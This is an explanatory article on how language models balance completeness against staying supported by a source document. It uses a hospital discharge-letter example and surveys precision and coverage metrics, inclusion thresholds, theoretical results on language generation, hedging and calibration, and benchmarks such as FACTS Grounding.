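# Complete answers and answers limited to the input: how language models are instructed and trained to balance the two

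## What it means for an answer to be complete or supported

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Much of its everyday work starts from a document, such as a contract to summarise, a patient's record to condense, or search results from which to answer a question. Readers generally want the output to contain everything in the document that matters to them and nothing that the document doesn't support. These goals conflict, because pushing a model to write more tends to add unsupported material, while holding it tightly to the document tends to make it leave out things the reader needs. Anyone who builds or evaluates such a system ends up choosing a balance between the two, moving the model towards it with instructions or further training, and checking whether that worked.

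The text or data that the model works from is the *source*. To compare an output with its source, researchers usually split the output into *claims*, single statements that a checker can mark one by one. A *supported claim* is one that the source states or entails. An *unsupported addition* is a claim that the source does not support, even if it happens to be true. An *omission* is a relevant fact in the source that the output leaves out. Hospital studies use much the same categories: Singh, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, sorted the errors in summaries for newborns leaving intensive care into omissions, unsupported assertions and contradictions. (A contradiction is an unsupported addition too, only a worse one.)

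Evaluators choose how finely to split a text into claims, so a count of claims means little without the splitting rule. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) split one set of hospital narratives in two ways and got 4,182 sentences or 9,108 smaller "atomic" claims.

### A discharge letter and three summaries

Suppose a hospital sends a family doctor a letter about a 74-year-old woman who is going home, and ten facts in the letter matter to that doctor. Summary A makes four claims, B makes twelve and C makes eight. These are the ten facts, with the summaries that state each of them:

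| Relevant fact in the letter | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| She came in with pneumonia | yes | yes | yes |
| The ward treated her with doxycycline | yes | yes | yes |
| Her kidney function worsened during the stay | yes | yes | yes |
| She is allergic to penicillin | – | yes | yes |
| She takes apixaban, a blood thinner | – | yes | yes |
| The ward stopped her ramipril, a blood-pressure drug | – | yes | yes |
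| She needs a kidney blood test within a week | – | yes | yes |
| She needs a chest X-ray in six weeks | – | yes | yes |
| She went home on 9 March | yes | yes | – |
| Her daughter will look after her tablets | – | – | – |

That accounts for all of the claims in A and C, and for nine of the twelve in B. One of B's other three claims is that doxycycline makes skin burn more easily in the sun. This is true, and the patient might well want to know it, but the letter doesn't mention sunlight. Another is that she had no fever when she left, which is likely, but the letter doesn't give her temperature. The last is that a district nurse will look after her tablets. According to the letter, her daughter will do that, so B has added an unsupported claim and is also missing the tenth fact.

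Two ratios describe the result:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims in the output}} \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\text{relevant source facts stated}}{\text{all relevant source facts}}$$

A has a precision of 1.0 (4/4) and a coverage of 0.4 (4/10). B's are 0.75 (9/12) and 0.9, and C's are 1.0 and 0.8. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) define the same two measures for long answers checked against retrieved documents, but call coverage "recall", as most of the literature does.

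Precision and coverage have different denominators. Precision depends only on what the model wrote, so a model can raise it by writing less. Santillana (2026) points out in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* that an answer with a single safe claim scores 1.0. Coverage depends on someone's list of relevant facts, and another doctor might have listed eight, or fifteen. Copying out the whole letter would score perfectly on both, so the two measures seriously conflict only when the output must also be short or in the model's own words.

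### Supported is not the same as true

An output is *faithful* if it agrees with its source, and *factual* if it agrees with the world, whatever the source contains. The distinction goes back at least to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), in which people checked one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for the London mayoral election. A model's summary correctly placed the election in 2016, but the article did not give the year, so the summary was factual but not faithful. In an example from *FaithBench* (2024), "water is odorless" is a true sentence but an unfaithful summary of a passage stating that water has a smell.

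Recent work such as *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) still makes this distinction, but usage varies. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that some researchers treat the source itself as the "fact", which makes the two terms equivalent. It therefore helps to know what each team checked the claims against before comparing their factuality scores.

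Studies differ on how many unsupported additions are true. Maynez and colleagues (2020) found that over 90% of the additions that came from outside the article were wrong. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022), a survey, reports another study in which more than half of the unsupported names and other entities were factual. The two studies counted different things, and the models they tested are now old. A finding from the 2020 study that probably matters more today is that models first trained on large amounts of general text produced the highest share of true additions. If that has continued, additions from current models are more often true, and also harder to spot. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept true additions that improved a summary, and the journalists who wrote the BBC's own summaries had often included some. Whether B's sentence about sunlight is a fault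 depends on what the summary is for.

"Faithful" has another meaning that is easy to confuse with this one. Many models write out their working before they answer, and *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) notes that "faithful" is sometimes used to describe working that accurately represents the model's internal reasoning. A summary can match the letter on every point even if the written working doesn't reflect the computation that produced the summary.

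It can be unclear whether an input entails a statement. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), junior doctors rated a model's summaries of 31 phone calls about heart-attack patients. In one call, the referring doctor mentioned cirrhosis and an altered mental state, and the summary added hepatic encephalopathy, the confusion that a failing liver can cause. The raters marked such inferences as hallucinations, the common word for unsupported output, but accepted many of them as clinically reasonable. A strict checker and an experienced physician will disagree about cases like this, and it isn't obvious that either is wrong.

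Chung and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale. Their clinicians labelled each claim as supported by the patient's record, not supported by it, or not addressed in it. They agreed 88.5% of the time on atomic claims from model-written narratives, but only 34.0% of the time on those that at least one clinician had labelled "not supported". Some of that drop comes from selecting for a rare label, but it also suggests that people find it hardest to agree on unsupported claims, which a precision score is meant to detect.

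### Why more of one tends to mean less of the other

By these definitions, an answer can be both complete and fully supported. A flawless summary of the letter would state all ten facts and add nothing. The trade-off arises because a model is more reliable about some claims than others and tends to write the reliable ones first. Suppose B opens with the same four claims as A. Only five of its remaining eight claims are then supported, a rate of 0.625, so B's overall precision of 0.75 overstates the reliability of the added claims.

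*FActScore* (2023) reported that the later a fact came in a model-written biography, the less often the evidence supported it. The paper suggested two causes: early facts such as nationality and profession are common in the training text, and early mistakes lead to later ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested these explanations separately with GPT-4o. When they asked for biographies of about 100 words, 94.5% of the facts were accurate, compared with 90.5% at about 500 words. The first sentence scored 97.08% and the second 92.01%. They then falsified the first sentence, for instance by shifting a birth date, and let the model continue. The sentences after it were about as accurate as before (91.17% against 90.79%), so early mistakes did not spread far. Adding more text before a passage did not make it less accurate either. Changing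 topic did help. Accuracy was 88.27% when the model divided its words between a person's early life and career, against 86.02% when it wrote the same number of words on a single topic. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model uses up its most reliable knowledge and then turns to less reliable knowledge.

That experiment tested one model writing from memory and checked its claims against the web. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, found a similar decline in long summaries, even though the models had the source documents to draw on. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the average support score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth of the summary to 0.61 in the last, on sources of about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers suspect a different cause, a shift in attention, which is the weighting that determines how much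 each earlier piece of text influences the next word. In most of the models they tested, attention moved away from the document and towards the model's own sentences as the output grew. Mistral-7B showed neither this shift nor a consistent decline in support. With so few models, this is only a correlation. But if the explanation is right, some of the loss of support in longer answers comes from a defect in particular models that might be repaired.

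Santillana's data contain a fairly close match for A and B. He asked models to explain Formula 1 race strategy from timing data, a setting in which fixed rules can derive a full list of the relevant facts. In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 averaged 4.3 claims per answer, with a precision of 0.89 and a coverage of 0.46. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 11.7 claims, with 0.82 and 0.84. (This is a single-author preprint, and software did all the judging.)

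Across models, though, answer length is a poor guide to precision and recall. Jafari and colleagues compared six models and saw a trade-off between the two only in the model that wrote the longest answers. On a set of general-knowledge questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote 8.1 claims per reference fact and reached 28.6% precision and 44.4% recall. GPT-4o mini wrote 5.2 claims per fact and reached 38.6% precision and 42.6% recall, so its precision was ten points higher and its recall less than two points lower.

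### What summary C shows

C is better than A because it has the same precision and twice the coverage. C leaves out one fact that B includes, the date she went home, but it has none of B's three unsupported additions. A reader who needs every fact and will check every line might still prefer B, but most would prefer C, and the usual formulas that combine precision and coverage would also give C a higher score.

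C also does better than a compromise between the other two. If A were lengthened by four claims, supported at B's rate of 0.625, it would have about 6.5 supported claims out of eight, while C has eight. To produce an answer like C, a model has to be better at distinguishing what is in the letter from what only sounds as if it should be.

*Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026) shows both a trade-off between completeness and precision and a way to improve completeness without losing precision. It describes a system that uses language models to extract facts about healthcare organisations and the software they use. The paper fits a confidence score to the extracted facts and varies the cut-off. At a precision of 0.90, the system kept 0.90 of the correct facts; at 0.95, it kept 0.72. The system's original fixed rule had kept only 0.63 of the correct facts at a precision of 0.94. The new score kept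 about 0.77 at the same precision because it ranked the same candidates better.

A doubtful claim can also be made vaguer instead of deleted. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) starts from long answers in which 92.3% of the claims had support. Deleting the weak claims raised this share to 98.8%. Replacing them with vaguer versions where possible raised it to 98.7% and preserved more of the supported detail. In B, "a district nurse will look after her tablets" could become "someone will help her with her tablets", which the letter supports.

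Something close to C also occurs in practice. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), the Arabic-focused model ALLaM kept about 80% of the source's claims under a length limit, with an unfaithfulness rate of 1.0%.

### Where a model's balance comes from

A model's *default balance* is the mix of precision and coverage in its answers when it receives no instruction about either. Training sets this default in several stages, and prompts can then shift the balance in the finished model's answers.

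*Pretraining* comes first and uses by far the most text. The model receives passages from books, websites and other collections and predicts each next token. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next tokens more probable. The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any text, but this objective does not require it to keep to one particular document.

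In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers collect prompts with example answers written by people or other models, and continue the next-token training on those answers. The model learns to imitate them, including any tendency to add background or leave things out.

In *preference training*, a person or another model marks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers can use these pairs to train a *reward model*, which scores answers, and then train the language model to score highly. Or they can skip the reward model and directly raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes DPO as stable and needing little compute, but limited to a fixed set of pairs that stays the same as the model changes.

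In *reinforcement learning with a reward*, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the full answer and $R$ its reward, training adjusts the model to maximize the average $R(x, y)$. The reward may come from a reward model or from a rule, such as a check of a mathematical result. It is often a single number for the whole answer. If the reward for a summary were its precision, B would receive 0.75, with no indication of which three claims were unsupported.

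A model receives *prompts* after training. The system prompt is text that a developer places before every conversation, and the user prompt is the request itself, often with the source attached. The model takes both as one input and continues the text. A *restrictive instruction*, such as "use only the letter", adds a few words to that input but doesn't change the model's weights.

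## Choosing the balance a task needs

Whether a claim belongs in an answer depends on how likely the source is to support it, and on what the reader gains or loses either way. Suppose that a supported claim is worth $b$ to the reader, an unsupported claim costs $c$, and a claim that the model leaves out counts for nothing. If the source supports a claim with probability $p$, including it is worth on average

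$$p\,b-(1-p)\,c$$

Leaving it out is worth zero, so the model should include the claim when this average is at least zero. Rearranging gives

$$p \ge \frac{c}{b+c}$$

The fraction on the right is the *inclusion threshold*. It depends only on the ratio of $c$ to $b$, so it can be set by deciding how many supported claims would make up for one unsupported claim, without estimating $b$ and $c$ separately.

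Take the hospital letter again, and suppose it is a poor scan, so that a model can't be certain what it contains. The model could make four claims:

| Claim | $p$ | Average value when brainstorming ($b=1$, $c=0.25$) | Average value in a clinical letter ($b=1$, $c=9$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes apixaban | 0.98 | 0.975 | 0.8 |
| The ward stopped her ramipril because of her kidneys | 0.9 | 0.875 | 0 |
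| Her own doctor should arrange the blood test | 0.7 | 0.625 | −2.0 |
| She must not restart ramipril before that test | 0.4 | 0.25 | −5.0 |

A doctor who is brainstorming questions for the next appointment will check each idea anyway, so a wrong one does little harm. With $c=0.25$ the threshold is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, and all four claims go in. In a clinical letter that other staff will act on, one error might cancel the benefit of nine correct statements. With $c=9$ the threshold is 0.9. The apixaban claim goes in, and the reason for stopping ramipril is exactly at the threshold, so including it neither helps nor hurts on average. The other two stay out. Including all four would be worth −6.2, compared with 0.8 for only the claims that meet the threshold.

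A threshold of 0.9 applies to each claim separately, while a target precision of 0.9 applies to the average over all the claims included. The two claims that pass the threshold have an expected precision of 0.94. A developer who asked only for an average of 0.85 could add the claim about the blood test, because the mean of 0.98, 0.9 and 0.7 is 0.86. The answer would meet that target even though the added claim loses 2.0 on average.

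Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, apply a cut-off of this kind to the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and justify it by the same unequal payoffs. They score each step of the reasoning by the share of its claims that a web search supports. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer, removing or toning down whatever came from low-scoring steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this raised the average factuality score from 67.8% to 79.8%. Those step scores came from outside checks, but a model in ordinary use has to estimate $p$ itself, so how well the rule works depends on how accurate that estimate is.

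### How the costs differ between tasks

Readers of a summary or minutes take every sentence as a report of the source. An unsupported addition misleads them about the source even if it is true, so $c$ is high either way. The worth of a supported claim varies more. For example, a family doctor will act on the penicillin allergy but probably not on the discharge date.

Data extraction also calls for a high threshold, partly because its omissions are visible. Someone can spot an empty cell in a table and fill it later, but a wrong number looks like a right one and affects every calculation that uses it. A stricter threshold also excludes some correct facts, as it did in *Every Edge Needs a Quote*. If the excluded facts have something in common, such as coming from badly scanned pages, the gaps will bias any statistics computed from the table.

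When a model answers a question from documents, the value of adding a claim depends on what the answer already contains. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) analyzes a similar problem for people deciding how many documents to read. An inventor searching old patents wants to know whether to file an application or abandon it. One document that describes the same invention settles this, and further ones add nothing. In a systematic review of a diagnostic test, each study instead shifts the estimate of how many cases the test catches. The reviewer keeps reading until the estimate is well clear of the clinically important level, or until the next document is too unlikely to change it. The same reasoning applies to writing answers. If a user asks whether a patient has ever reacted badly to an antibiotic and the answer is yes, one supported claim is enough, whereas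 a question about which antibiotics she has had calls for every supported claim.

Advice breaks the assumption that an omission costs nothing. If leaving out a supported warning costs the reader $m$, then omitting a claim is worth $-pm$ on average, and the condition for including it becomes

$$p \ge \frac{c}{b+m+c}$$

Suppose the patient herself asks what to do about her tablets, and that missing a real warning about ramipril carries a penalty of 20 points. With $b=1$ and $c=9$, the threshold for including that warning falls from 0.9 to 0.3. At $p=0.4$, leaving the warning out loses 8 points on average and including it loses 5. Telling her to ask the doctor before she restarts ramipril is probably better than either. These penalties are invented, and a hospital would have to estimate its own, but they show why one global setting of "be cautious" can be wrong within a single answer, where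 caution may mean leaving out a diagnosis but including a warning.

### When the source is incomplete

Suppose the family doctor asks which antibiotic the patient had and what precautions she should take with it. The letter names doxycycline but gives no precautions. A *partial answer* names the drug and states that the letter gives no precautions. This is the natural default for reporting and extraction, since every claim in it is supported and the doctor can see what is missing.

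The model could also add that doxycycline makes skin burn more easily in the sun, and label this as general knowledge that isn't from the letter. A strict precision score would still count that sentence as an unsupported addition. The label removes most of the harm for the doctor, because she won't mistake the sentence for something the ward wrote. The sentence could still be false, so the model needs good grounds for it. Anyone who allows labelled additions should also decide beforehand how to score them, or the model will lose points for following its instructions.

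A *question back* makes sense when the answer depends on something the reader knows but the source doesn't contain, such as whether the patient is still taking the drug. Answering it takes the reader some time. In a job that processes ten thousand letters overnight, there is nobody to ask, so the model has to list the uncertainty for someone to review later.

*Declining*, or saying only that the letter does not contain the answer, is right when no relevant claim reaches the threshold, but it is a poor response when the source answers part of the question. Luo and colleagues compared their claim-by-claim method with training that teaches a model to decline when it is likely to be wrong. Their score combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, up to an expected number. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the average score was 65.6 before any further training,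 30.2 after training to decline, and 69.1 after training to keep the reliable content. Training to decline scored lowest for all four models in their main comparison. An answer without supported claims scores zero, so the measure was bound to favour partial answers, and claims were checked against web evidence instead of a given source. Still, the size of the drop suggests that all-or-nothing declining withholds a lot that readers could have used.

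### What the theory of language generation proves

All of this assumes that a system must give up some completeness to avoid errors. Theorists have asked whether this tradeoff is mathematically necessary, and their answers depend heavily on the definitions they use.

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game between an algorithm and an adversary. A "language" is any infinite set of strings, which one can think of as the set of all valid statements. Both players know a list of candidate languages, which may be infinite. The adversary secretly picks one of them, $K$, and reveals its strings one at a time, so that every string in $K$ eventually appears. After each one, the algorithm must output a string in $K$ that the adversary hasn't yet shown. It gets no feedback on whether it was right. The algorithm succeeds "in the limit" if, from some point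 on, it makes no errors.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm can succeed for every countable list of candidates, meaning any list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This was surprising because Gold and Angluin had shown decades earlier that *identifying* $K$ in the same game is impossible for most interesting lists. The new algorithm keeps narrowing the set of strings it generates from until that set lies inside $K$, which it can do without identifying $K$.

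The algorithm gives up *breadth*, the range of valid strings it can produce. Suppose the candidates are the set of all strings and the set of strings with even length. After a thousand even-length examples, an algorithm that produces only even-length strings can't be wrong, but if $K$ contains all strings, it misses every one of odd length. Here the first odd-length example would show that $K$ contains all strings, but with an infinite list of candidates, the adversary can often leave some doubt of this kind unresolved forever, and the algorithm may end up generating from a vanishingly small part of $K$. Researchers call such a loss of variety *mode collapse*.

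Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether an algorithm could avoid both errors and mode collapse. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, answered no for a large class of generators, which includes every system that writes one token at a time and therefore current language models. In their version, the training examples are random draws from $K$. A generator is *consistent* if, as the training set grows, the probability that it can output anything invalid or already seen goes to zero. It has *breadth* if the probability that it can output every unseen string of $K$ goes to one. They proved that no generator in the class has both properties when identification is impossible for the list of candidates.

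The proof uses such a generator to identify $K$. If the generator had both properties, its possible outputs and the training examples would eventually make up exactly $K$. One can compute whether a token-by-token generator can output a given string, so one could compare its possible outputs with the candidates on the list and find the match, which Gold and Angluin's results rule out.

Two of the assumptions matter a great deal in practice. One is that the generator sees only valid strings. If training also includes examples marked as invalid, Kalavasis and colleagues show that consistency and breadth are possible together for every countable list, and they read this as support for training on human feedback. The other is that breadth means covering all of $K$. They found that allowing a finite number of omissions doesn't help, at least for generators that eventually stop changing, but requiring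 only a fixed share of $K$ does. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, put the valid strings in a fixed order and measured the share that an algorithm covers in longer and longer stretches from the start. They constructed an algorithm that eventually stops making errors and still covers a positive share. Later that year, their *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) raised the guaranteed share from one eighth to one half. Even an algorithm that knows what $K$ is can't guarantee more, because the adversary can name about half of the strings first, so by this measure avoiding errors doesn't reduce the breadth an algorithm can guarantee.

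Small changes to the question bring the conflict back. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) stresses that the guarantee of one half is an average from the start of the list, which can hold even if the algorithm produces none of the strings in long stretches further along. Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, add deadlines, so that a string counts only if the algorithm produces it early enough. For some lists, an algorithm that eventually stops making errors then covers a share of zero. An algorithm that keeps making errors, at a rate that shrinks towards zero, can again reach one half if the deadlines are loose enough.

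Tolerating more errors doesn't always increase breadth. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, study uncountable collections. For any error rate above zero and any breadth up to one half, they construct a collection on which an algorithm can reach both values. No algorithm can make fewer errors on that collection or gain breadth by making more. They note that an algorithm can lower its error rate by repeating correct strings, which leaves its number of distinct wrong strings unchanged. Repeating correct claims would likewise raise a precision score that counted repeats.

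These theorems don't show that a deployed model must choose between a complete summary and a supported one. Breadth in the theorems concerns everything a model could ever output, whereas a summary's coverage concerns a finite list of facts in one document that the model can read. Kalavasis and colleagues also count a generator as inconsistent if it gives an invalid string any probability above zero, so their theorem implies nothing about how often a real model errs. They list the rate at which errors trade off against breadth as an open question. Developers train current models on examples of bad answers, which is roughly the condition under which the impossibility disappears. Ganju and colleagues themselves remark that the prediction of inevitable mode collapse looks increasingly at odds with practice.

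### Expressing uncertainty instead of leaving claims out

A more practical reason for the tension is that models can't reliably distinguish their correct claims from their errors. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue this in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* for short factual questions that a model answers from memory. They also cite the theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues as proof that pushing errors below a critical rate forces a drastic loss of variety. This overstates the theorem, but the rest of their argument doesn't depend on it.

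They distinguish *calibration* from *discrimination*. Confidence is calibrated if about 70% of the answers given 0.7 are right. It discriminates if right answers get higher values than wrong ones. A model that gives 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but useless for the inclusion rule, because all its claims fall on the same side of any threshold.

Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of questions wrong. Its discrimination was 0.71, meaning that a randomly chosen right answer had a 71% chance of getting a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. To bring wrong answers down to 5% of all questions, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. With discrimination of 0.85, the top of the range they found in published studies, it would still withhold about 28%. The share withheld fell below 5% only when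 discrimination was 0.95 or more. The exact figures depend on the simulated distributions, but any model whose confidence scores overlap this much for right and wrong answers will have to withhold some right answers to avoid wrong ones.

Their proposal is to keep the uncertain claims and word them as uncertain. They define a hallucination as a *confident* error, so that a wrong answer with a suitable hedge no longer counts as one. If a model is 60% confident in each of a hundred answers and its confidence is calibrated, withholding them all discards sixty correct answers, while hedging keeps them. They call the goal *faithful uncertainty*. "Faithful" here refers to a match between a model's wording and its own confidence, and has nothing to do with a source document. To measure confidence, they ask the model the same question repeatedly and take the share of its answers that do not contradict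 the original one. They compare this with *decisiveness*, the probability that a reader would give the claim from its wording alone. For a response with a set $A$ of claims,

$$\text{faithfulness of uncertainty}=1-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\left|\text{decisiveness}(a)-\text{confidence}(a)\right|$$

Under the inclusion rule, a hedge reduces both the loss from a wrong claim and the gain from a correct one. Suppose "the letter probably asks her own doctor to arrange the blood test" loses only 1.5 if it is wrong, instead of 9, and gains 0.8 if it is right, instead of 1. The threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.65, so the model includes the claim at $p=0.7$. But if "probably" forces the doctor to look the matter up anyway, the correct claim may gain only 0.5. The threshold is then 0.75, and the model leaves the claim out. Nearly certain claims are better without a hedge. The apixaban claim, for example,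 is worth 0.80 stated plainly and 0.75 hedged. Hedging therefore rescues some useful claims, but only if readers can use a doubtful statement and the model hedges the right claims.

Current models are not good at matching their hedges to their confidence. On a version of the faithfulness score that gives all confidence levels equal weight, Yona and colleagues found that leading models scored 0.5 to 0.7, where 0.5 means that the hedges carry no information about confidence. A model's hedges could still be useful if it used words like "perhaps" consistently in its own way, because a reader could learn what they meant. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this on 13 models and 11 datasets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* For each hedging phrase, they computed the model's average confidence in the sentences that contained it and used that average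 to predict its confidence in new sentences. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most models ranked their phrases in a fairly stable order across datasets, but much of this stability came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A reader can probably learn something from whether a model hedges, but much less from whether it chooses "likely" or "possibly".

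Training may improve this. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) builds examples by sampling many answers, splitting one into claims, estimating the model's confidence in each and inserting a matching hedge. This takes a lot of computation, and Yona and colleagues also point out that an example that teaches a model to be unsure of a fact becomes wrong if the model later learns that fact.

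Even perfect hedging would leave the errors a model makes confidently. Yona and colleagues accept this and call them "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can remove. The problem is more serious when a model works from a source, because repeated sampling measures whether its answers agree with each other, not whether they match the source. If it writes every time that a district nurse will look after the patient's tablets, its measured confidence will be high and it won't hedge, even though the letter gives that job to the patient's daughter. Yona and colleagues' proposal excludes long answers and contradictions of a source text, so its benefits for summaries and extraction remain untested. For those tasks, checking the output against the source would be a better guide than the model's confidence.

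Yona and colleagues also consider the objection that users prefer decisive answers, and reply that a hedge can be limited to a single date or line of code. That works in a conversation, where the reader can ask a follow-up question. It works less well for someone who needs a clean record. A field for allergies has no room for "possibly penicillin", and whoever copies the entry into the next system may drop the first word. About six of every twenty entries with a well-calibrated confidence of 0.7 will be wrong, and the reader can't tell from the hedges which ones. Hedging therefore leaves the reader, rather than the model's developer, to decide which entries to trust. When a vaguer version of a claim is still useful, the model can give that version instead, as in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, and it can go into the record without a hedge. Otherwise the record should contain only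 the claims that pass its threshold, and the uncertain ones should go into a separate list of queries. For the scanned letter, apixaban would go into the record, and the list would ask who arranges the blood test and whether she may restart ramipril before the test.

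## Measuring support and coverage together

To know whether a system has reached its intended balance, an evaluator has to measure both precision and coverage. It is best to list the relevant facts for measuring coverage before reading any outputs, because a well-written summary can easily change the evaluator's idea of what was relevant.

To rank systems, evaluators often combine precision $P$ and coverage $R$ (for "recall") in a single number called F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

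$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. A summary that stated one of the ten facts in the hospital letter and nothing else would have an ordinary average of 0.55 but an F1 of only 0.18. A more general version has a weight, $\beta$. Values above 1 favour coverage and values below 1 favour precision:

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P+R}$$

The three summaries of the letter score as follows:

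| Summary | Precision | Coverage | $F_{0.5}$ | $F_1$ | $F_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

C has the highest F1. If precision matters more ($\beta=0.5$), C's lead grows and A's score rises almost to B's. If coverage matters more ($\beta=2$), B scores higher than C, because B's one extra fact now outweighs its three unsupported additions. B and C change places at a $\beta$ of about 1.55, so the choice of weight may determine which answer ranks first.

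F1 also has a built-in inclusion threshold, and it is a low one. Let $S$ be the number of supported claims, $n$ the number of all claims and $m$ the number of relevant facts, and suppose that each supported claim states a different relevant fact, as in these summaries. Then $F_1=2S/(n+m)$. Adding a claim that the source supports with probability $p$ changes the expected score to $2(S+p)/(n+m+1)$, which is an improvement only if

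$$p>\frac{S}{n+m}=\frac{F_1}{2}$$

This threshold cannot exceed 0.5. For summary C it is 0.44, so a model tuned for F1 would add some claims that are more likely to be wrong than right. That suits brainstorming, but the clinical letter needed a threshold of 0.9. With a general $\beta$, the threshold is $F_\beta/(1+\beta^2)$. For a near-perfect summary, it reaches 0.9 when $\beta$ is about one third.

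Anyone who can put a number on the harm of an unsupported claim can score the answers with it directly. If a supported claim earns 1 point and an unsupported one loses 9, A scores 4, B scores −18 and C scores 8. If an unsupported claim loses only 0.25, B is slightly ahead of C, by 8.25 to 8. These totals depend on how many facts each letter contains, so they are harder to average over many letters.

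Plain coverage also gives every fact the same weight, so leaving out the penicillin allergy lowers the score no more than leaving out the discharge date. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this in a benchmark of questions about images. Human annotators list the relevant facts for each question and mark some as essential. An answer counts as accurate if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing on the list, in the image or in common knowledge. Separate figures for coverage and contradiction are useful to a developer choosing between models with similar accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had accuracy of 46.1% and 44.1%, but Gemini covered the essential facts in 68.4% of its answers and avoided contradictions in 57.3%, while GPT-5 managed 59.9% and 64.7%.

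### When nobody has listed the facts

The list of relevant facts takes a lot of work to write, and many published metrics don't use one. FActScore measures only precision. A language model splits a biography into short factual statements, and the score is the share of them that Wikipedia supports. The average leaves out biographies that the model being tested declines to write.

Wei and colleagues (2024) added an estimate of recall in SAFE, short for Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. A language model splits an answer into facts, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, drops those that are irrelevant to the question and checks the rest with Google searches. If it finds $S$ supported facts and $N$ unsupported ones, the score is

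$$P=\frac{S}{S+N}\qquad R_K=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right)\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

where $K$ is the number of supported facts that the evaluator assumes a reader wants. VeriScore, which Song, Kim and Iyyer introduced in 2024, uses the same formula but extracts only claims that evidence could settle. An opinion or a piece of advice therefore doesn't count as an unsupported fact.

$K$ is a guess at the length of the full list of facts, used in place of the list itself. The F1 scores in the table above use $K=10$. With $K=4$, A and C both score 1.0 and B scores 0.86. With $K=20$, B scores 0.56 and C scores 0.57. Wei and colleagues set one of their values for $K$ to the median number of facts in the models' own answers, and VeriScore also uses a median. Adding a few long-winded models to a benchmark will then raise the number of facts required of every model, although readers' needs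 haven't changed.

A bigger problem is that $R_K$ counts any supported fact. At $K=10$, a summary could get full recall by giving the date of the letter, the name of the ward, the hospital's telephone number and seven similar details, without mentioning the allergy. Santillana objects that such metrics estimate recall from an incomplete set of facts. The objection could be stronger for F1@K, which uses a number, $K$, in place of a set of facts. $R_K$ is better understood as a penalty for short answers. It is useful when answers are suspiciously brief, but it can't identify which facts are missing.

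### Rejecting answers that miss the request

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark also works without a list of facts, but it disqualifies answers that fail to address the request. Google DeepMind (2024) announced it as a test of whether answers are both accurate with respect to their source and detailed enough to satisfy the user. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its 1,719 prompts, each of which contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request and an instruction to use only the document.

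Language models judge each answer in two stages. They first decide whether it is *eligible*, meaning that it adequately addresses the request. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks why a company's revenue fell, and the answer is that the company "faced challenges". The document supports this, but the answer is ineligible because it doesn't help the user. The judges then decide whether the document supports every claim that needs support. An answer counts as inaccurate if it is ineligible or if even one of those claims is unsupported.

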